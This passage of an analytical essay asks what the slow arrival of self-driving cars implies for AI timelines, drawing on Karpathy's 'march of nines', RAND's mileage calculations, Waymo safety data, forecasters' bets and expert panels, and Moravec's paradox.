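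His claim about profit is also doubtful. If Waymo's agents spend less than two minutes working on each ride, other expenses may be larger. One commenter on Hacker News ranked the vehicle as the largest expense, at more than $150,000 for each of Waymo's Jaguars and a reported $75,000 for the next model. Empty driving must also add to expenses, since Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles in California without a rider.

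The prediction about LLMs is the only one of the five that touches on AI going wrong, and Brooks treats the problem as product engineering. His examples are fabricated legal citations and nonexistent library functions that a chatbot gave him. He expects companies to compete over mechanisms for restraining LLMs, but most of those mechanisms have not been invented yet. He sets no test for when a model counts as boxed in and gives no probability that the restraints will work.

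## The engineers' case: rare failures and slow adoption

Brooks argues from how long past technologies took to spread. Engineers who worked on self-driving cars give a more specific reason for the delay: a car can drive well almost all the time years before it can drive safely without supervision. The best-known version of this argument comes from Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. He made it in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*.

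### The march of nines

In about 2014, a friend who worked on Google's self-driving project took Karpathy for a ride around Palo Alto. The car drove perfectly, and Karpathy thought the product was very close. The project, by then called Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public six years later, in one set of suburbs. Karpathy now says he is "very unimpressed by demos", and he notes that Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986.

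Andrej Karpathy calls the work between a demonstration and a product the "march of nines." A system that works 90% of the time has its first nine. The second takes it to 99% and the third to 99.9%, and in his experience each nine has taken about as much work as the one before. He thinks his team got through two or three nines in his five years at Tesla, with more still to go.

If each nine of reliability, meaning each tenfold cut in the failure rate, takes the same amount of work c, then reaching a failure rate of p takes c × log₁₀(1/p). Going from one failure in ten to one in 100,000 therefore takes four times the work that produced the first working demonstration. Yet each nine prevents fewer failures than the one before. The second prevents nine in every hundred attempts, the third nine in every thousand, and the fourth nine in every ten thousand. Someone who rides occasionally sees nearly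 all the improvement at the start and then what looks like a standstill, although the engineers are working as hard as ever.

Karpathy's rule of thumb that each nine takes a constant amount of work is imprecise because he doesn't say whether to count nines per trip, per mile or in some other unit. A car that completes 99% of its ten-mile trips fails about once in 1,000 miles, so it has two nines per trip but three per mile. Constant work also doesn't imply constant time, because a company that doubles its engineers or its computing may reach the next nine sooner. The rule comes from one practitioner's experience on one project, and he was unsure how many nines that project had covered.

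Karpathy also limits the rule to work where failure does serious harm. The gap between demonstration and product is small in casual programming, because a broken hobby project hurts nobody. He compares serious software to driving, since one bug can expose the personal data of millions of people. He grants, though, that "bits are a million times easier" than anything physical. Patel objected that much of the delay in driving came from developing basic perception and common sense, which newer AI models already have. Karpathy replied that he was not sure how much of that they have.

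### Why rare events dominate

If a hazard such as a mattress sliding off a truck at night turns up once in a million miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet it about once in 83 years, so most people never do. Waymo's fleet was driving more than four million miles a week in February 2026 and would have met it about four times a week.

A hazard that a car meets once in a million miles hardly matters by itself. But if there are a thousand different hazards that rare, a car meets one of them every thousand miles, and a car that handled all of them badly would be far more dangerous than an ordinary driver. Once engineers have dealt with the common situations, nearly all the remaining failures come from these rare hazards. Nobody can list them in advance. Engineers discover them by driving the cars, and a hazard ten times rarer takes ten times as many miles to find. So even if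 each extra nine of reliability takes the same amount of engineering work, the driving needed to discover what to work on grows tenfold each time. Simulation helps with hazards that engineers have thought of, but much less with the others.

### How many miles would prove a car safe?

The rarity of failures also makes success hard to demonstrate. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American policy research institute, calculated how hard, using human drivers as the benchmark. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

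Call that rate F. A car that is exactly as deadly as the average human driver has a chance of (1 − F)ⁿ of covering n miles without a death, which is very close to e^(−Fn) when F is tiny. To claim with 95% confidence that a car is no worse than the benchmark, a company has to drive so far without a death that a car at the benchmark rate would manage it only one time in twenty:

e^(−Fn) = 1/20, so n = ln(20)/F = 2.996 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

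A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Google had 55 cars at the time, and they had covered 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

The easiest test that Kalra and Paddock set assumes that nobody dies. Measuring a death rate near the human one to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a car kills 20% fewer people than human drivers do, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take about 11 billion miles. Waymo would need around 53 years to drive that far at its February 2026 pace. If the true improvement were only 5%, the distance would rise to 215 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the easiest test takes only 3.9 million miles for injuries, or two months for the hundred cars.

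No company could therefore have shown by test driving alone, before selling its first ride, that its cars were as good as human drivers at avoiding deaths. It had to rely partly on other evidence, such as simulations and reconstructions of past crashes, and then collect the remaining miles while carrying passengers. Kalra and Paddock recommended a similar approach, with pilot programs and rules that regulators revise as results come in. A careful company would start with a few cars in an easy place, as Waymo did in the suburbs of Phoenix.

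The calculation simplifies by treating the human death rate as fixed, though it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013 and was back up to about 1.20 in 2024. It also assumes that a fleet's performance stays the same, though companies keep updating the software, and that failures are independent, so a failure in one car doesn't change the chance of a failure in another.

### When every car needs help at once

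That last assumption failed during the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025. The cut affected 130,000 customers at its height, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and police had to direct traffic. Waymo's remote staff could not keep up with the cars' requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights.

Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that the same procedure had worked in smaller outages. It blames the backlog on the spike in requests and does not mention communications. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, so some cars may have lost contact with the staff just when they needed help. A commentator at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others.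 Clearing such a jam can require moving one car before another, which is awkward when remote help handles each car separately. Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

On an ordinary day, a dark traffic signal is a minor problem for one car, and someone in an operations centre can deal with it in seconds. In a citywide outage, every car has the same problem in the same hour. Human drivers also slow down at dark signals, but they do not all wait for advice from one small team. Millions of ordinary miles would not have revealed this weakness, because the relevant test is a large blackout, and the fleet had been through very few by December 2025. Safety researcher Phil Koopman says in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that a company that gets a blackout wrong should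 have to prove it can handle an earthquake.

### What the crash record shows

The same cars crash much less often than people do. Researchers have compared Waymo with human drivers in several ways and found this difference each time, at roughly the same size.

Kusano and colleagues used the crash reports that companies must file with federal regulators to make two peer-reviewed comparisons with human drivers, one published in 2024 at 7.1 million miles and the other in 2025 at 56.7 million. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises both. The 2025 comparison divided crashes into eleven types and found the largest improvement at intersections. A team that included the reinsurance company Swiss Re counted insurance claims instead. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that this team also compared Waymo with recent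 car models that have modern safety aids, and found reductions almost as large, of 86% for property damage and 90% for bodily injury.

The most useful check is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. The researchers reviewed the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024. Companies report scrapes that no ordinary driver would, so the researchers judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, 22% met that standard, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo.

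| Comparison | Driverless miles | Outcome | Waymo against human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | Police-reported crashes | 55% fewer |
| | | Crashes with any reported injury | 80% fewer |
| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | 56.7 million | Injury crashes at intersections | 96% fewer |
| | | Crashes that injured pedestrians | 92% fewer |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Property-damage claims | 88% fewer |
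| | | Bodily-injury claims | 92% fewer |
| IIHS | About 50 million | Crashes worth reporting to police | 68% fewer |
| | | Injury crashes | 81% fewer |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Crashes with any reported injury | 82% fewer |
| | | Crashes with a serious injury or a death | 95% fewer |

The IIHS researchers did their own analysis and still found 81% fewer injury crashes, nearly the same as Waymo's own figure over a longer period. But their data was not independent, because Waymo supplied both the crash reports and the mileage. The results varied by city. Waymo had 76% fewer reportable crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. No other company publishes its driverless mileage, so the researchers could not calculate a crash rate for any other company.

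Waymo discloses most of the limits of its comparison. The comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to compare, and it includes no significant snow. It adjusts for where in each city the cars drive but not for the time of day. The human benchmark that the cars beat includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so it is a lower standard than sober, attentive driving. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on roads Waymo has already mapped.

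Another possible flaw is that the cars are often empty, and an empty car has no occupants to injure. Waymo responds that crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle also fell by 82%, and that count doesn't depend on whether anyone was in the Waymo. This is good evidence against the idea that empty cars explain most of the improvement.

Seventeen years after Google started its project, the evidence on injuries is strong, but mileage alone still cannot show whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Waymo's 271.3 million miles come within 2% of the 275 million that RAND's test requires, but that figure applies only if nobody died. Waymo does not report deaths separately and says it has not driven far enough to test them. Its percentages imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 for human drivers. If one of the three killed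 someone, RAND's test would require about 435 million miles, and with two deaths it would require about 578 million. The national benchmark also includes freeways and country roads, so it is a poor match for city taxis.

The number of nines also depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Waymo's cars go about 1.5 million miles between crashes with a reported injury, so roughly 99.9999% of miles are free of one. In California they go only about 200 miles between stops for remote help, so 99.5% of miles are free of a stop. The service works despite such frequent stops because each one normally takes a few seconds of someone's time, though they took much more on the day of the power cut.

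Karpathy told Patel that the companies have not removed the person from the car, only moved them out of sight. He added that he knew nothing about how Waymo's system worked, and staffing figures that Waymo released four months later, with one agent on duty for every 43 cars, suggest that most of the driver's labour has gone. His claim that self-driving is nowhere near finished is better supported, because his test is that people no longer need a driving licence. By that test, Waymo has reached the necessary reliability for only one kind of driving, in fifteen cities. Getting there took a long time but produced a usable product, which fits Karpathy's description of the remaining problems in AI as difficult but tractable.

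### Invention, application and adoption

The difficulty of making self-driving cars reliable delayed the first product. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, explain why a technology still spreads slowly once it works. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates four stages that forecasters often run together. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption occurs when a person or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which use grows, sometimes after firms, habits and laws have changed. Each stage has its own pace, so a breakthrough in methods is weak evidence of when their use will become widespread. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, and they argue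 that it spreads especially slowly where mistakes can endanger people.

The stages also slow each other down. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan writes that adoption "puts a speed limit on innovation" and gives self-driving as an example. He argues that AI systems have already learned what they can from the internet and now have to learn by doing. For cars, this means encountering rare hazards on real roads. That experience helps make the cars safer, but a company may drive more only as its cars become safer. Engineers can't escape this loop with a better idea in the laboratory, and I take the loop to be the main point of the friction argument.

 

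The record so far supports a slow start more than a slow pace throughout. The first public driverless service came about six years after Karpathy's ride in 2014, and Waymo then needed nearly five more years to reach five cities. It added ten more cities in 2026. New technologies often spread slowly at first and then quickly, so the early years are a poor guide to the whole period. Half a million rides a week is still a very small share of the driving Americans do.

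Caution of this kind also depends on enforcement. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks of one serious accident, and insurers and courts can make a careless company pay. Where nobody can enforce caution, or where the people who deploy a system don't suffer the consequences of its failures, there is less reason to expect slow adoption.

### Slow arrival and low danger are separate conclusions

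Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI will change the world slowly and that the alarm about it is excessive. Narayanan says, in remarks reported by the technology publisher O'Reilly, that even recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, would probably follow the usual pattern. He welcomes work on AI safety but sees no need for extraordinary steps such as a pause in development. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars discuss each other's work, separates the claim that innovation and diffusion are slow and messy from the claim that laws against catastrophic harm from AGI would be premature because they would aim at the wrong targets. The reviewer thinks the second claim matters more to lawyers and gets too little attention in the texts.

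Karpathy accepts most of the first claim but does not go on to make the second. He expects AI to spread gradually and economic growth to stay near its usual 2% a year. Yet he told Patel that his "personal big fear" is that humanity ends up on the sidelines and loses its power, and he mentioned the film *WALL-E*, in which machines look after idle and helpless people. That is a fear of decline rather than extinction, but he is not predicting that all will be well. He thinks it will take about ten years to build AI agents that can do the work of an employee, which is long only compared with the forecasts he was criticising.

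To infer low risk from slow arrival, Narayanan and Kapoor must also assume that people will notice problems and correct them in time. The history of self-driving cars gives this some support. Regulators stopped Cruise, and Waymo changed its software after the power cut. But in both cases the failure was local and visible, and the people in charge could switch the service off.

### How much did the cars change engineers' minds?

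Karpathy says he gets many of his intuitions from self-driving because he spent five years on it. He says that watching a demonstration take so long to become a product was "formative" and reinforced his views on timelines. His account is good evidence of how he understands his own reasoning.

He never says what date he would have given without those years at Tesla, so we can't tell how far the experience moved his estimate. He also gives other reasons for the ten years, including about fifteen years of watching AI forecasts go wrong and a list of things that AI agents could not do in October 2025, such as remember what a user had taught them. When Patel asked why a decade rather than one year or fifty, he said that he was averaging all this out and that it "just feels like a decade".

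Chris Urmson's experience at Google is weaker evidence still. He went from hoping that his son would not need a driving licence to talking about a phase-in over 30 to 50 years, but he was revising a forecast about cars and drew no conclusion about AI in general. To measure whether working on self-driving changes engineers' AI timelines, researchers would have to ask engineers for their timelines before and after the work, and put the same questions to similar engineers who worked on something else.

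## The opposing case: one late technology teaches a small lesson

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to lead a team at OpenAI, bet in early 2016 at even odds that people in ten US cities would be able to take self-driving taxis by July 2023. Nearly everyone he talked to disagreed, so he made about a dozen bets of this kind. He conceded in July 2023 and concluded in an essay, *Self driving car bets*, that the delay should make people a little more sceptical about AI timelines, but not much.

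Christiano put the chance of self-driving cars in ten cities at 60% in April 2016, 50–60% in mid-2017 and less than 50% by 2018. In hindsight, he thinks he should have said 30–40% in 2016. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours looking into the field, and as an outsider he could not tell how far "pretty good" was from "good enough". Scores on academic benchmarks made the gap look smaller than it was. He expects a similar gap in other uses of machine learning, so he agrees with Karpathy on this much.

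Christiano does not think the loss is much evidence about AI in general. A forecaster who gives something a 60% chance should expect to be wrong four times in ten, so one failure is not very surprising. He adds that his AI forecasts over the same seven years were too slow about as often as they were too fast, although he doesn't list them and tells readers not to take his track record on trust. In 2023 he gave a 30% chance of transformative AI by July 2033, meaning systems with the economic effect of cheap simulations of any human expert. He had already lowered that figure because of the cars and other slow technologies, so citing the cars to lower it again would count the same evidence twice.

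But he doesn't say what the figure would have been without the cars, so readers can't check that the effect was small. His estimate for self-driving cars fell from 60% to 30–40%, which cuts the odds by a factor of 2.25 to 3.5. If he had made the same cut to reach his 30% for AI, he would have started between 49% and 60%. He would presumably reply that he has spent thousands of hours on AI. One reader rightly objected that extra hours don't help someone whose basic model is wrong, but the people who worked on self-driving cars knew their field far better than Christiano did, and they were right to doubt him.

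### Who believed the promises

Christiano disputes the common story that the whole field was wildly optimistic. Most of the people he asked, in technology companies and universities, thought even a 50% chance was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars thought that figure was crazy. He blames the reputation for optimism on vague headlines, Elon Musk and high company valuations. A high valuation doesn't show that investors expected success. If a company would be worth $100 billion with working cars and nothing without them, a 10% chance of success justifies a price of $10 billion.

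Three engineers are a small sample, and someone looking for people to bet against will meet a lot of sceptics. Forecasters with nothing to sell were sometimes very optimistic too. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, *In what year will half of new cars sold in the US* (2017) asked when half would be fully autonomous. It closed at the start of 2020 with an estimate of December 2031 from 242 forecasters. Americans buy about 16 million new cars and light trucks a year, and no carmaker yet sells one that can drive itself wherever its owner likes. Goldman Sachs expected only 1–2% of vehicles sold worldwide in 2026 to have even Level 3 features, and says higher levels of automation have arrived more slowly than it forecast in 2022.

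More disciplined forecasts were available at the time. In autumn 2015, Kapoor and MacDuffie began planning a forecasting tournament on electric and autonomous vehicles with the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his company, Good Judgment. They concluded in *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge* (2017) that 2016 had fallen short of electric-car advocates' optimism.

If Christiano is right about the engineers, the lesson of self-driving cars is to trust the people who build a technology over those who sell it. He thinks this favors earlier dates for AI, because the researchers he most respects thought 30% by 2033 was too low. But he chose which researchers to respect, and many AI researchers work for companies that sell the technology.

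A larger sample comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025 with 339 experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found only small differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. The average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans in most fields, and 28% to one in which it has improved little since 2025. Industry staff were not noticeably more confident or more sceptical than the others, so deferring to them would have changed the panel's forecasts very little.

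### When the tenth city arrived

A reader of the essay asked whether Christiano would bet at even odds on July 2028, and he said yes. The milestone he now had in mind was that the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the fifty largest US cities. His median, the date he thought equally likely to be too early or too late, was two and a half years away, about January 2026. He had first typed two years but changed it within a minute, and he told readers to take that as a sign of how unstable the number was.

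Good Judgment Open's *In how many US metropolitan areas will Waymo One* (2025), a question on another public forecasting site, lists the four areas that Waymo served in May 2025. The table adds the cities where Waymo has opened since then.

| City | Waymo service opened | Among the 50 largest? | Running count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin | By May 2025 | Yes | 4 |
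| Atlanta | Later in 2025 | Yes | 5 |
| Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio | January to February 2026 | Yes | 9 |
| Orlando | February 2026 | No, about 60th | 9 |
| Nashville | By September 2026 | Yes | 10 |
| Denver, San Diego | September 2026 | Yes | 12 |
| Tampa | September 2026 | Close to the cut-off | 12 or 13 |

Waymo was operating in ten cities by March 2026, but only nine of them were among the fifty largest. Las Vegas would be the tenth if Zoox's service there counts, although its rides were free and covered only a small part of the city. So would San Jose, if it counts separately from San Francisco. Without either, the tenth city came by early September, when Denver and San Diego opened. Compton reports that Waymo let riders in gradually there, after tens of thousands had signed up. Dallas opened to everyone only in August, and San Antonio and San Diego in October, so the date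 would fall in the autumn if only open access counts.

Christiano's revised median was therefore one to nine months too early, which is close for a number he had changed within a minute. His 2016 bet allowed a little over seven years for service to reach ten US cities of any size. It had reached that many by March 2026, almost ten years after the bet.

Some of his bets were stricter and required the service to cover more than half of the commutes in each city, allowing for bad weather and for where people live and work. His median estimate for ten such cities was January 2027, which now looks too early. Waymo took its cars off all US freeways in November 2026 after several traffic incidents, according to FOX 13's *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities*.

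Christiano also claims that a forecast of 10% in 2016 would have been about as unreasonable as his 60%. He argues that by July 2023 the technology and the rules were far enough along that the exact date depended on chance. When he conceded, a reader named eight cities where Cruise was giving rides, had announced a service or seemed to be preparing one. A few months later the San Francisco accident led GM to halt Cruise everywhere. Without the accident, ten cities might have had service by 2024. But the accident and Cruise's handling of it suggest that the company was expanding faster than it safely could, so those eight cities may never have been as close as they looked. This history gives only weak support to Christiano's view that 10% was too low.

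### What one miss is worth

Christiano gave a 60% chance that ten cities would have service by July 2023. Fewer than ten did, so his forecast received a Brier score of 0.36, where lower is better. A forecast of 30% would have scored 0.09, and one of 10% would have scored 0.01. If ten cities had had service by then, the same three forecasts would have scored 0.16, 0.49 and 0.81. The 10% forecast scored best, but it would have scored much worse than the others had the outcome been different.

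The miss also helps us decide whom to believe. A sceptic who said 10% gave a 90% chance to what happened, and an optimist who said 60% gave it a 40% chance. The result favours the sceptic by 0.9 to 0.4, or 2.25 to 1. Someone who had trusted both equally should now put 69% of their trust in the sceptic.

A more confident forecaster should lose more trust after a miss. Suppose an executive's flat promise meant a 95% chance of success and a sceptic gave 10%. The miss then favours the sceptic by 0.9 to 0.05, or 18 to 1, and someone who trusted the two equally should raise their trust in the sceptic from half to about 95%. People should therefore have learned a lot from the cars if they believed Musk and very little if they already doubted him. I think this explains much of the quarrel over how big the lesson is.

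Christiano lost money on a dozen bets, but they were all on essentially one event, so repeating the bet added almost no evidence. The evidence still favours the sceptic by about 2.25 to 1. If a dozen independent events had each failed to happen, it would favour the sceptic by 2.25 to the twelfth power, or about 17,000 to 1.

The executives' promises overlap in a similar way, though not completely. If every pair of n outcomes has correlation r, their average is about as informative as the average of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent outcomes. Twenty promises with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore about as informative as 1.9 independent ones, and even with a correlation of 0.1 they are only about as informative as seven. Nobody has measured the correlation for the promises on Brooks's chart, but it was probably high, since they all depended on the same kind of software.

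### The panel's forecasts of driverless rides

LEAP asked what share of US ride-hailing trips Level 4 cars would provide in 2027 and 2030. Unlike the executives, its panellists gave ranges as well as central estimates. They included 60 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. About 1,400 members of the public also took part. In the table below, each main figure is the group's median central estimate. The brackets give the group's median 25th and 75th percentiles. Each forecaster sees a 50% chance that the answer will fall between their own two percentiles.

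| Group | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7% (2.3% to 15%) | 20% (8% to 35%) |
| Superforecasters | 2% (1% to 4.2%) | 8% (4% to 20%) |
| General public | 5% (2% to 8.6%) | 12% (5% to 20%) |

Everyone started from a share of 0.27%, which Murphy and colleagues estimated for late 2024. They divided Waymo's 250,000 rides a week, or about 36,000 a day, by roughly 13.6 million ride-hailing trips a day. But Waymo reported the 250,000 figure in April 2025, after months of rapid growth, so the share in late 2024 must have been lower.

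In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains how he reached 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. He assumed that the share would double every year, so three doublings take 0.27% to 2.2% and six take it to 17.3%. He then considered why he might turn out to be wrong. Tesla might suddenly turn its existing cars into driverless taxis, or an accident might provoke regulators. He noted that a single flat year would matter a great deal because the growth compounds. By my arithmetic, it would halve his 2030 figure to about 8.6%, close to the superforecasters' median.

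Mayland's 2027 forecast was far below the median expert's, which his interviewer gave as 7.3%. He guessed this was because he gave regulation and physical obstacles more weight than the experts did. He compared AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. At 13.6 million trips a day, 7.3% is about 993,000, nearly the million a day in the plan Waymo and Jaguar Land Rover described in 2018. After years of missed dates, the median expert still expected the country to have that many driverless rides a day by 2027.

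### Where the share stands now

The share in late 2026 is probably between 0.5% and 0.8%. The lower figure is based on Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026), which reports that Waymo provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week. That is about 71,000 a day, or 0.53% of the panel's estimate of all trips.

The higher figure takes more guesswork. Hubbard estimates that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, and about 55% of the fleet in Herger's table is there. If Waymo's cars elsewhere are as busy, its national total is about 640,000 rides a week. Tesla claims to have driven about nine million unsupervised miles between early September and early December, or 700,000 a week. At ten miles per ride, Waymo's ratio in February, that adds 70,000 rides a week, for a combined total of about 100,000 a day, or 0.75%. The true share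 is probably lower, because Waymo's newer cities are probably quieter than California and ride-hailing as a whole may have grown since 2024.

Driverless services would have to give about three or four times as many rides as they do now to average 2% over 2027, and nine to thirteen times as many to reach 7%. Waymo grew tenfold between May 2024 and March 2026, so the superforecasters' figure is still possible. But its California rides in September were only 50% above a year earlier. At that pace, the national share in 2027 would be about 1%, which is below the experts' 25th percentile and at the superforecasters'.

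One such result wouldn't show that the experts are badly calibrated, because they gave a share below 2.3% a one-in-four chance. LEAP asks many questions, which allows a check that Brooks's dates don't. If far more than a quarter of the outcomes fall below the experts' 25th percentiles, the experts expect too much.

The panellists' reasons have also had mixed results. One sceptic wrote that Waymo's technology couldn't scale because engineers had to tune it for each region, "down to individual intersections". Waymo then opened in at least nine more cities in 2026. An optimist started from Waymo's plan to go from 1,500 cars to 3,500 in 2026 and assumed the fleet would keep growing by a factor of 2.3 a year, reaching 8,200 cars at the end of 2027 and 104,000 at the end of 2030. The fleet is already somewhat larger than planned. But the same calculation gave only 1.4% of rides at the start of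 2028, which was closer to the superforecasters' forecast than to the experts' until the optimist added an allowance for Tesla.

Goldman Sachs also forecasts that driverless taxis will have about 8% of the US market in 2030, with 35,000 cars. Mayland says he drew on a Goldman Sachs analysis, and other superforecasters may have done the same, so their agreement with the bank isn't independent confirmation.

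### Bets on Level 5

In March 2022 John Carmack, a programmer best known for the video games *Doom* and *Quake*, made a $10,000 bet about self-driving cars with Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of the programmers' website Stack Overflow. Carmack wins if fully self-driving (Level 5) cars are commercially available to passengers in any of the ten largest US cities by 1 January 2030. The loser gives the money to charity.

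Waymo already serves six of those ten cities, but that doesn't settle the bet, because its cars are only Level 4. Atwood could therefore win even if millions of people in the country use driverless taxis, so his winning would not prove that the technology failed.

Metaculus has collected probabilities on a similar question, *When will these degrees of self-driving car autonomy be developed*. In early 2025 its 193 forecasters put the median date for commercially available Level 5 cars at June 2030, with a 25% chance of a date before October 2026 and a 25% chance of one after July 2037. October 2026 has now passed without anyone claiming Level 5. The forecasters had given that outcome a 75% chance, so it is very weak evidence against them. Their median is only five months after the deadline for Carmack's bet, so they thought he had somewhat less than an even chance of winning.

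### The same forecasters were too slow on mathematics and code

In the same survey as the ride-hailing question, LEAP's experts forecast the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days. The best score in April 2025 was 19%. The median expert expected 31% by the end of 2025, 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50% by 2030.

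These forecasts covered the benchmark's three easier tiers. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the fourth and hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, had corrected many of the problems that June, so the comparison isn't exact. Even so, a forecast of 55% on the easier tiers by the end of 2027 looks far too low when a system solved nearly all the hardest problems in 2026.

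Experts also underestimated AI progress in programming. In November and December 2025, LEAP asked about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of programming-contest problems. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

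That jump was less dramatic than it sounds because, as a reader pointed out, the hard section had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total. On a test this small, a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 58%. But LEAP's question was about the best score on the test, so a model had already reached the experts' figure for 2030.

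The institute had already described the same error in a September 2025 paper, reporting that both subject experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three older benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (a large multiple-choice exam) and QuaLITY (reading comprehension on long passages). One LEAP panellist recalled that the best score on MATH had risen from 7% in 2021 to 90% in 2024.

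General caution isn't a reliable guide. Superforecasters gave lower forecasts than the experts for driverless rides and look closer to the truth, but on FrontierMath the two groups gave roughly the same forecasts, and both were much too low.

Mayland changed his approach with the subject. His forecast for self-driving cars was well below the median expert's. But he gave a 40% chance that AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, by 2030, while the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave about 20%. He considered that problems people find extremely hard may be easier for a machine, and that the head of Google DeepMind had said a solution might be near. The forecasting question is still open, so it is too early to know whether he was right to go higher.

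### Which past cases to compare

People can draw opposite lessons from real history depending on their reference class, the set of past cases they use as a guide to a new one. Brooks compares powerful AI with electrification, container shipping and self-driving cars, all of which took decades. Someone who compares it with mathematics and coding tests finds several cases in which results came years earlier than forecast.

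A made-up example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose a person gives equal weight to a sceptical view of AI progress, which puts the chance of powerful AI by some date at 10%, and a fast view, which puts it at 60%. Their overall estimate is 35%. Suppose the two views had also given 10% and 60% chances of self-driving taxis in ten cities by July 2023. When the taxis are late, the person raises their weight on the sceptical view from 50% to 69%, and their estimate for powerful AI falls to 25%.

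Now suppose the two views had also given 10% and 60% to a benchmark result, and this time the event happens. That favours the fast view by 6 to 1 and raises the estimate from 25%, where the cars alone had left it, to 46%. After one late technology and one early result, the person expects powerful AI sooner than they did at the start.

The example assumes that cars, mathematics and powerful AI share a single rate of progress. If progress in one has little to do with progress in the others, neither the car result nor the mathematics result should change the estimate much. A sceptic can fairly say that the benchmark results belong in a different class from cars, but then has to explain why powerful AI belongs in the same class as cars.

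Two explanations seem natural, and the evidence so far doesn't distinguish between them. One is that cars, unlike mathematics programs, have to act in the physical world. The other is that the ride-hailing forecasts were about how widely people would use a product, while the benchmark forecasts were about what a system could do in a test. Narayanan, who helped to run LEAP, would stress the second explanation, since he argues that invention can be fast while adoption stays slow. If he is right, software that doesn't act in the physical world should also spread slowly, however well it does in tests.

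A LEAP forecast about ordinary software use could help explain why the cars were late. The median expert expected generative AI, which produces text and images, to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. Experts gave a 25% chance that the figure would be below 9%. A result well under 9% would suggest that slow adoption was a large part of what delayed the cars, while one far above 18% would make the cars' physical surroundings the more likely explanation.

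## Does difficulty with bodies predict difficulty with reasoning?

If self-driving cars were late because they have to act in the physical world, their lateness may be poor evidence about machines that only reason. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily reach an adult's level on intelligence tests and at checkers, while it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. Moravec's paradox, as people now call it, is that perception and movement are easy for people but hard for machines, while much formal reasoning is the reverse.

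Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been sensing and moving for roughly a billion years, and natural selection has kept improving the parts of the brain that do it. Those parts work without our noticing, so picking up a cup seems to take no skill. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are still bad at it. Moravec thought this was why it seems difficult, and that it was not very difficult in itself.

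In the same passage, Moravec also wrote that reasoning is "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and works only because much older knowledge of sensing and moving supports it. His first claim, that abstract thought is not difficult in itself, implies that a machine with no body could become very good at it. The second implies that the same machine should reason badly about most things, because it lacks the knowledge that comes from having a body.

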